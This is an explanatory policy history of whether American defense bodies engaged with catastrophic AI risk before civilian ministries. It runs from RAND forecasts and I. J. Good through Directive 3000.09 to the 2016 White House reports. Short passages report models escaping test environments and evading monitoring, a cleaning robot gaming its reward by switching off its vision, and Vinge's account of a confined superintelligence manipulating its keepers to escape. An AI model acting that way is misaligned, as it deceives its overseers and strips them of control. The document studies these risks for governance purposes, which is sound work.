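# Whether and why defense establishments engaged with catastrophic AI risk before civilian ministries

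## What counts as engaging with catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes or enables mass death or the breakdown of a society, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. People who work on AI policy often say that defense establishments, including military research agencies, advisory panels and security think tanks, were already planning for this risk while civilian ministries, such as departments of science and commerce, were still focused on other issues.

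People close to the American defense world disagree about how well it has handled advanced AI. Mitre (2025) testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on behalf of RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US military. The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, called the emergence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most mental tasks, plausible and urged the national security community to "take it seriously—and plan for it". Four months later, Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, was more critical. He said in the ChinaTalk interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that present bias and slow adaptation had left that community unprepared.

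The answer bears on who should govern AI, and the US government has already given defense and intelligence officials a role. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". In August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new federal AI task force, whose members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

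If defense bodies saw the danger before civilian ministries did, their record is an argument for giving them the lead. That argument is much weaker if the danger they saw was a malfunctioning weapon and a different danger now needs governing.

### Four dangers under one name

The claim combines several dangers, and the most familiar is the failure of a military system. A weapon, or software that feeds a weapon, does something its operators did not intend, such as picking the wrong target or firing without an order. Military engineers treat this as a safety problem. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, requires them to eliminate hazards where they can and minimize the rest, and it defines thresholds for acceptable risk. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software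 that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right. A single failure would usually fall far short of a catastrophe, but it could become one if the system controlled very destructive weapons or if the same fault ran through a whole fleet.

AI can trigger escalation to war even when every machine works as intended. For example, software that sifts radar and satellite data might flag a likely attack, leaving commanders minutes to decide. If they raise the alert level of their forces, the other side's software could flag the alert as preparation for a strike, and its commanders could respond in kind, though neither government had chosen war. The danger comes from the speed of the exchange and officers' trust in the software's output, so engineers may never find it if they test only one country's system.

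Misuse is when someone uses an AI to cause harm and the AI does what they ask. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under this heading in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Mitre gave the senators a cyber example in which a company announces a model that can do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans.

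Loss of control is the hardest risk to define. It means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes a passive form, in which people cede control, from an active form, in which AI systems undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. The active form stems from misalignment, in which a model has acquired goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the coin was moved, the agent still went to the old location. It had looked competent throughout training but had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin. The harm such an error can do depends on where the system runs, particularly on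 how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do.

Loss of control is most serious with AGI and with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly everything, because people might never regain control of such a system. But the term, read literally, also covers much smaller events, such as a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who said that loss of control remains "poorly defined to date". An agency that uses the term in a strategy paper may mean either kind of event.

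The evidence is also changing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. By October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had written, in a letter included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. Escaping a test environment is one part of losing control, but far from all of it.

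These dangers overlap. A model that can break into networks by itself is useful to a criminal and would also be harder to contain if it were misaligned. A history still needs to treat them separately, because they gave different parts of government different reasons to pay attention. The Pentagon buys weapons, so it could hardly avoid asking what happens when one fails, but no department had a comparable stake in loss of control.

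### Catastrophic and existential risk

Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk and covers only dangers that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes a catastrophe, which demands the highest level of state response, from an existential event, which overwhelms every state's ability to respond.

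Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Both definitions are narrower than common usage. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people in one country would be a catastrophe by most standards, but it might not meet the legal definition. An outcome in which people survived but permanently lost any say over their own affairs would not count as existential under the statute.

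Catastrophe, a lower bar than human extinction, is the right standard for testing the claim about defense establishments. An official who prepares for an AI-assisted biological attack is engaging with catastrophic AI risk, even without a view on extinction. Such preparation is therefore not evidence that anyone in the department took superintelligence seriously.

### Which bodies count as defense

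A defense establishment consists of a defense ministry, its armed services, research agencies, war colleges and advisory panels, and the think tanks that work mainly for it. The US ministry is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. A civilian ministry is a department or office for science, industry, standards, regulation or home affairs that does not command forces or gather intelligence. The Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a clear example, and the Department of Homeland Security also counts as civilian for most purposes. Several of the most important bodies are harder to classify.

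The NSA gathers intelligence, but it belongs on the defense side because it is part of the Pentagon, and in the June 2026 order the Secretary of War acts "through the Director" of the agency. It is less clear that its AI work counts as engagement with catastrophic risk. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Congress has told the agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Such guidance is about securing AI rather than protecting people from it, although a stolen model can end up with someone who will misuse it.

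The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds speculative research for the spy agencies. It comes under the director of national intelligence, not the secretary of defense. ODNI's *Leadership* page describes the director as head of the intelligence community. Because IARPA is not a civilian ministry either, and counting its projects as the Pentagon's would inflate the defense record, intelligence research needs its own category.

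The Department of Energy is a civilian department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its under secretary for nuclear security and its director of science answer to the same secretary. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security grouped the energy secretary with the defense secretary and the intelligence chiefs to secure data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It makes sense to classify the department's work by task, since what the weapons laboratories do resembles defense work and what the science office pays for does not.

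This report counts the State Department as civilian because it commands no forces. But its under secretary for arms control and international security handles many of the same weapons questions as the Pentagon, and an arms control bureau has more experience with mass-casualty scenarios than a trade office does.

Congress's armed services committees are the easiest bodies to misclassify, because they oversee the Pentagon but are not part of it. In this case, legislators engaged first and ordered the Pentagon to follow. In July 2025 Senator Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to make the secretary of defense set up a steering committee on AGI, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. That December Congress enacted a similar requirement under a vaguer name. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists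 the Pentagon's deadlines as April 1, 2026, for forming the committee and January 31, 2027, for reporting to Congress.

Congress passed that requirement in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual defense policy law to which members attach all sorts of provisions, so an AI clause in it did not necessarily come from the Pentagon. The NDAA for fiscal year 2023 wrote definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk into law. An op-ed in Breaking Defense had argued that the measure would help the Defense Department understand the threats it faced. But the bill came from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (*Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, 2022), and it made the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for assessing such risks. The secretary of defense is one of many officials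 they must involve. According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), Homeland Security published its first assessment at about the end of October 2024, some ten months after the legal deadline.

### Four tests of engagement

Naming the danger in an official document is the weakest test of engagement, because it shows only that someone in the institution had heard of the idea. Officials can also name a danger in order to set it aside. A 2016 White House report, for example, discussed superintelligent AI but concluded that the subject should have little effect on current policy. It also matters who wrote the document. Mitre's testimony is evidence of engagement by RAND, not by the Pentagon. Secrecy makes the dates unreliable, because defense and intelligence agencies may have written about a danger years before they mentioned it in a public paper.

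Paying for research is a stronger sign of engagement, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another, but how strong depends on the amount and the purpose. The Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The purpose of military spending can be hard to determine. More reliable target recognition, for example, makes a weapon both safer and more effective, and the budget line alone doesn't show which the agency wanted.

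The standard American example of a binding rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012. The department revised it in 2023, but an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), so 2012 is the date to use when comparing who acted first. Trump ordered a further update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The directive binds only the Pentagon and covers only the failure of military systems. A rule against misuse or loss of control would have to bind private companies, over which the Pentagon has little authority outside its own contracts.

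The most demanding test is whether staff can refuse, delay or change a system. Directive 3000.09 passes this test for the weapons it covers. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The NSA's new role is weaker than it looks by this measure. Its director can decide that a model is a covered frontier model, but developers take part voluntarily, the government gets at most 30 days of access before they release the model to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any licensing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it. This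 is a fair complaint about accountability, but designating a model still doesn't let the director block it.

The US government can go much further when it chooses. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the government.

A government body can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, even for a single danger such as AI-assisted hacking. The Commerce Department was early on research into what the models could do. Before the June 2026 order created the NSA's role in testing, Commerce already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The order then made the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security jointly responsible for the new testing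 scheme. Commerce is the only cabinet department in that section with just a consulting role, and it is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult before designating a model.

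## What did military research bodies do about machine dangers before 2016?

The American military paid for much of the early research on AI and wanted more capable machines. In the late 1950s the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the Navy, backed Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort images. After a press demonstration in July 1958, the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The article presented this as progress, not a hazard.

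In the 1960s the largest funder of AI research was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who set up its computing office in 1962, wanted computers to help commanders and scientists think, and the office went on to support AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. In his 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider had granted that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work. He set the matter aside because he expected a long and productive partnership between people and computers first, and the rest of the essay is about how to make it work.

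### RAND's forecasts and its skeptic

RAND, which worked mainly for the Air Force in its early years, came closer to studying danger. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) collected forecasts from 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, on six subjects that included automation, the prevention of war and future weapons. It used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The technique was meant to keep persuasive or famous experts from swaying the others.

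The automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, which resembles what people now call AGI. The median answer was 1990, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1984 and 2000. Almost all the panelists thought automation would cause a very serious unemployment problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The war panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10%. If one came, its members thought a surprise attack was the least likely cause, at 7%. They gave 11% to inadvertence and most of the rest to the escalation of a political crisis or a smaller war.

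Gordon and Helmer's study reported a predicted date for a genius-level machine and a concern about accidental war, but they did not connect the two. They closed by warning about war, the unequal distribution of resources, mass unemployment and genetic engineering. The weapons panel forecast battlefield computers and robot sentries as new capabilities. When Gordon and Helmer considered what automatic decision-making in industry might mean for the armed forces, they suggested it could help direct combat.

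Other RAND work of the period also treated automation as a social problem. Bellman (1964), in *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, urged people to face its effects on the economy and politics instead of hoping they would resolve themselves. Harrison (1966), in *Bibliography on Automation and Technological Change and Studies of the Future*, compiled the reading list for a RAND project on the subject, which eventually ran to some 800 entries. A military think tank paid for this serious research into harm from machines, but the research was about joblessness.

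According to Brey (2001), RAND also recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother worked there, to evaluate the AI research led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the field to trying to turn lead into gold. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the program he and his colleagues had written lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus argued that human thought depends on abilities no digital computer could have, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the incidental.

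Newell and Simon attacked Dreyfus's paper vigorously, but the dispute was about what computers could do. Dreyfus did not suggest that a capable machine would be dangerous, and anyone at RAND who believed him had less reason to prepare for such a machine.

### Good and Vinge on superintelligence

The best-known early statement of the worry about superintelligence is in a paper that I. J. Good drafted while he was a consultant at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that serves the Pentagon. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. His CV, which Virginia Tech hosts, lists eleven years at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, three at the Admiralty Research Laboratory, and then the IDA consultancy from 1962 to 1964. He finished the first draft of the paper in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, according to a note quoted in flyingpenguin's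 *Good 1964*. The note also thanks an IDA employee for typing it.

The argument starts from a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never have to invent anything again, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

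That proviso raises the problem of loss of control, but Good wasn't arguing for caution. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and goes on to a theory of how the brain works. The paper grew out of talks at a university conference on biocommunications and a meeting of electrical engineers. The note connects the paper with IDA only through Good's job and the typing, so it's weak evidence that a defense body was thinking about superintelligence.

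Three decades later, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented a darker version of the idea at an event run by a civilian agency. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he named human extinction as one possible result. He thought that Good had failed to follow the idea to its most disturbing consequences.

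Vinge considered two safeguards and rejected both. The first was to confine the machine and examine its output, but a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have what felt to it like years to devise "helpful advice" that set it free. The second was to build rules into the machine. Vinge expected rules strict enough to be safe to make the machine less able, so competition would favor more dangerous machines without them. He thought competition would also defeat bans, because every advance in automation gave such an economic and military advantage that a country that outlawed it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first.

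Vinge gave the paper at a symposium of NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio. NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) lists him among four keynote speakers and gives the meeting's purpose as encouraging ideas for exploring space over the next thousand years. Hosting a speaker commits an agency to very little. If hosting Vinge did count as engagement, a civilian agency would have been many years ahead of the Pentagon on existential risk.

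### False alarms in nuclear early warning

The armed forces learned most about dangerous machines from their own equipment. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense command (NORAD) and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. The Air Force then built a separate test center in Colorado Springs so that technicians would no longer have to run tests on the live warning computers.

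A faulty chip worth less than a dollar caused the false attack warnings of June 3 and June 6, 1980. To check its communication lines, NORAD continually sent test messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers decided that the shifting numbers made no sense. Engineers later changed the test messages to report only the state of the line and added checks to catch corrupted data.

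The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report an error, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had registered as rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers later had the system cross-check its data against data from a satellite in a different orbit.

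None of these systems used AI in the modern sense, but their false alarms put officers in the same position that AI in early warning could create. Both militaries took the failures seriously and fixed the faults they found, but neither concluded that it should rely less on computers. The Soviet Union went further in 1985, when it deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation if a strike killed the leadership.

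### The Strategic Computing Initiative and its critics

DARPA published the plan for its Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983, a month after the Petrov false alarm, which the Soviet authorities kept secret. The agency proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on faster chips and AI. The demonstration projects were a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the commanders of a Navy carrier group manage a battle. DARPA also expected that in defense against nuclear missiles, events would move so fast that people would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

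That prospect alarmed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that began at a Xerox laboratory in California in 1981. Severo Ornstein, who had helped build ARPA's computer network, wrote its critique in 1984 with Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman. They argued that all complex computer systems fail when they meet situations their designers did not foresee, and that war is full of such situations. They thought AI would not remove that weakness and might make it worse, because officials who believed a machine could reason would trust it too much. They also objected that faster weapons left less time for human decisions, which became the reason for automating those decisions, which then made the next crisis even faster.

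DARPA went ahead with the program and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade, then ended it without building the general machine intelligence it had promised in the plan.

In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the Navy, raised a similar objection when he resigned from a Pentagon panel on the computing needed for President Reagan's proposed missile defense. He argued that nobody could test the software under real conditions before the war in which it had to work, so nobody would ever have grounds to trust it. The rest of the panel concluded that the software was feasible if the designers avoided central control. By the mid-1980s, the Pentagon had thus heard clear warnings about the danger of escalation, mostly from computer scientists who opposed its plans, including some it had employed.

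### How Directive 3000.09 works

In November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which turned concern about automated weapons into a rule. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets a person has chosen.

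The purpose is to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The cause can be a coding error, a confused operator or an enemy who feeds the weapon false signals. Hitting a single truck by mistake would count, so the term covers events far smaller than a catastrophe.

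The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though many people have taken the phrase to mean that a person must approve every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst's reading that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Because the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, officials can require more human judgment for a weapon that searches for targets over a city than for one that shoots down incoming rockets, but a breach is also hard to prove.

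The testing rules require engineers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". If the weapon can't complete an engagement in the time the commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not start choosing its own targets when it loses contact with its base. Engineers must run the tests again after any change to the software to check that the safety features still work.

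The 2012 directive required senior review of autonomous weapons but exempted semi-autonomous weapons, jammers and similar non-lethal systems used against equipment, and supervised systems that defended bases or ships from sudden attack, as long as these supervised systems did not select humans as targets. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other autonomous weapon twice. Before development began, they examined the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon reached the field, they examined the test results, the training and a full legal review. The deputy secretary could waive the senior review in an emergency, but not the legal review.

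The January 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps this structure. It divides the acquisition official's role between two under secretaries, replaces the chairman with the vice chairman, and adds an exemption for supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed craft. It also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. The waiver paragraph no longer makes an exception for the legal review, although another paragraph still requires the services to conduct one. Under a new line in the definition of failure, minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

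In the 2012 text, "loss of control", which appears several times, seems to refer mainly to an enemy or a hacker taking over a weapon. The policy statement at the front refers to losing control "to unauthorized parties". Most of the later passages leave those words out, so they could be misread as early warnings about runaway AI. The 2023 version refers instead to "interference" by such parties.

Both versions leave out cyber weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that other policies covered them and the department saw no need to add them. So a program that broke into networks and spread by itself would not need this review, even though it would be harder to recall than a missile.

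It is also unclear whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The article gave two possible explanations, that no program had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that in January 2023 an official declined to say whether any weapon had been reviewed since. The rule may still have discouraged program managers from proposing weapons that would need the approval of three senior officials, but outsiders can't distinguish that effect from a lack of interest in such weapons.

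### Paying for robots with morals

Before Carter signed the directive, the services had paid for some research on how armed robots could go wrong. The Army Research Office funded Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, who from 2006 worked on an "ethical governor", software meant to stop a robot from firing when the shot would break the laws of war. The Office of Naval Research paid for a 2008 report by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University on the risks and ethics of military robots.

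In 2014 ONR granted $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale to study how to give robots a sense of right and wrong. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, who led the work, gave the example of a robot medic that is carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken leg. The robot must decide whether to stop and, if it does, whether it may cause the Marine severe pain to prevent a fatal bleed.

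These grants meet the funding test more clearly than anything ARPA paid for in the 1960s, because their subject was how a machine ought to behave. That question is related to the later problem of alignment, since both require engineers to get human norms into a machine that will face situations they did not plan for. But the robots were meant for narrow jobs under military command, and the Navy also stood to gain a machine it could trust with more work. The grant averaged $1.5 million a year, compared with the $120 million a year that DARPA had planned for Strategic Computing three decades earlier.

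### Which dangers the military had engaged with by 2015

The claim that the defense establishment acted early is strongest for the danger that military systems would fail. By 2016, the Pentagon had identified that danger, paid for research on it and written a binding rule. It had also created the authority to refuse or change a system, but there was no public case of it using that authority.

Military work on escalation was more practical. Officers and engineers responded to false alarms by changing equipment, which is better evidence of engagement than a paragraph in a strategy paper. But they treated the alarms as faults in particular machines. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not the software that advises commanders, so it did not apply to the warning systems where the false alarms had occurred.

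Misuse of AI barely appears in military research before 2016. The Pentagon worried about enemies hijacking the military's weapons, but it had no public rule or program to address civilians' use of commercial AI to cause mass harm. The nearest thing was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, announced in 2013, a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. Its organizers wanted faster defense, but attackers can also use software that finds flaws.

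The military had prepared for one form of loss of control, in which a weapon behaved in ways its designers had not expected, and required a way to switch such a weapon off. The public record up to 2015 contains no Pentagon program, budget or rule for a system that resisted being switched off, although fifty years earlier a consultant at a defense institute had described a machine that would make such measures necessary.

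## Which American agencies first studied the risks of advanced AI?

Civilian officials at the White House published the first detailed American policy document on superintelligence in October 2016 and concluded that the subject should barely affect policy. Two Pentagon advisory panels studying AI in the same period also set AGI aside, but they warned that engineers could not reliably predict what a neural network would do. Defense and intelligence agencies then funded research on that problem for several years. In 2023, the Commerce Department received the first legal powers over the companies that build advanced AI.

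### The White House workshops of 2016

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, held public workshops on AI in 2016. Many speakers at the first two wanted the government to focus on short-term problems, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that there would be plenty of time to address AGI later and that jobs and privacy should come first.

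OSTP held the June workshop, on safety and control, with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, announced that 17 technical experts would take part. The university's example of the problem was a self-driving car that has to get through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The organizers thought such problems would be even harder when a system changed its own behavior through learning or dealt with other systems that were also learning.

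Defense and intelligence officials took part from the start. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists Robert Rahmer of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, in the same session as Dario Amodei, then at Google and now the head of Anthropic. John Launchbury of DARPA spoke the next day. A university research center funded by the NSA helped sponsor the first day. But the White House had called the meeting, and a civilian office turned the discussion into a government document.

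### What the White House concluded about AGI

The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. The Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the subcommittee that developed the report, but the Defense Department, the NSA, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were also members, so they share some responsibility for it.

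The council described the intelligence explosion that Good had imagined in the 1960s. In the bad version, humans would lose control of their destiny "at best" and be "extinct at worst". This meets the first test of engagement, which is naming the danger, for both loss of control and existential risk. The council then agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

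It argued that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should fix the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, which would build the skills to handle worse problems, and pay for some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The first of the argument's two assumptions is that work on today's faults carries over to more capable machines. Some of it does. The council quoted at length from a paper that Amodei and others had just written, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess learns to switch off its own vision. This is a small version of a general problem, and solving it would help with larger ones. Other work, such as improving privacy rules, would not help with a machine that resisted being switched off.

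The second assumption is that officials would have time to change course. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Holdren and Smith, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer, wrote in the covering letter that human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years. If it was that far off, waiting was reasonable as long as somebody watched for signs that the forecast was wrong.

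The council did propose to watch. It recommended that the subcommittee track milestones in AI and report on them regularly to senior officials, that the government follow progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was likely to arrive soon. Researchers at the workshops had suggested what to look for:

- one system that could do a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning
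- a single method that replaced several specialized ones
- "transfer", in which a program that had learned to translate English into Spanish could then learn Chinese to French, or how to write Russian poetry, much faster

Large language models have since done most of what the last two items describe. The council also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder.

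President Obama took the same position in a Wired interview that autumn. He said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security problems, though he thought it prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies how to control superintelligence, quoted the interview in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. If the Pentagon paid little attention to AGI in 2016, it was partly following the president's priorities.

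A companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, went further on research. It came from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, and it discussed software that rewrites and improves itself. The plan called for ways to check that such a system still followed its designers' original goals, to confine it while people evaluated it, to let it infer what its users wanted, and to give it values that would provably survive the rewriting. This is a research agenda for loss of control, and it includes the confinement that Vinge had dismissed as hopeless in 1993. However, the agenda takes up only one paragraph, and the plan set priorities without giving any agency money to pursue them.

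The White House's request for public comments drew 161 responses. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed work on how to keep an algorithm from resisting human interference, and described it as ready to fund. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, a large military contractor, wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, reported however that most researchers were skeptical of superintelligence. It worried instead that machines would make decisions too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor, and asked the government to consider limiting their speed and scale in some settings. MIRI called the White House report "very promising", which suggests that the people most worried about superintelligence had come to expect little from governments.

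### The Defense Science Board on autonomy

In November 2014 the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of buying weapons asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts, how the armed forces could make more use of autonomous systems. The board finished collecting information in August 2015, nine months before the White House set up its subcommittee, and published its study in June 2016 (Defense Science Board, 2016).

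The board's main advice was to move faster on autonomy. It thought the technology had reached a tipping point and that rivals would exploit it if the United States did not. It mentioned AGI in passing, noting that nobody needed to solve the long-term problem of general intelligence to build valuable systems with a limited purpose.

The members were more careful about those limited systems. They warned of "high-regret outcomes", especially when an enemy was trying to deceive or hijack a machine. A machine might reason in ways its operators could not follow, or fail to detect a situation its designers had not planned for. If it kept learning in the field, its earlier test results would no longer apply, and the members asked how anyone could evaluate systems when "every time they are used they change themselves". They recommended that machines record the reasons for their actions, that people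 be able to correct or stop them in time, and that red teams, independent groups who think like an adversary, attack each design at every stage from first concept to use.

The study also shows that experts who took one danger seriously could add to another. Among other capabilities, the board invited readers to imagine a system to control the "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons", which would find and exploit unknown software flaws in real time. Computer scientists had objected to DARPA's plans in 1984 because such speed was dangerous, but the board treated it mainly as an advantage.

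Judged by the four tests, the board identified the risk that military systems could fail and recommended good precautions against it, but it had no money for research and no authority over any weapon.

### What JASON told the Pentagon

The Pentagon's research office also consulted JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government on technical matters since 1960. It asked whether people could trust intelligent machines to perform correctly, and whether engineers could build in enough security and control to make sure of it. The office asked because it wanted artificial general intelligence and because it had noticed the open letter of January 2015, in which AI researchers and public figures such as Stephen Hawking called for work on the pitfalls of AI. In its instructions to the panel, the office argued that "we must develop the science base" for general intelligence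 in machines, because existing robots coped badly with unfamiliar surroundings.

Officials gave JASON its first briefings on June 27, 2016, the day the White House's workshop at Carnegie Mellon opened.

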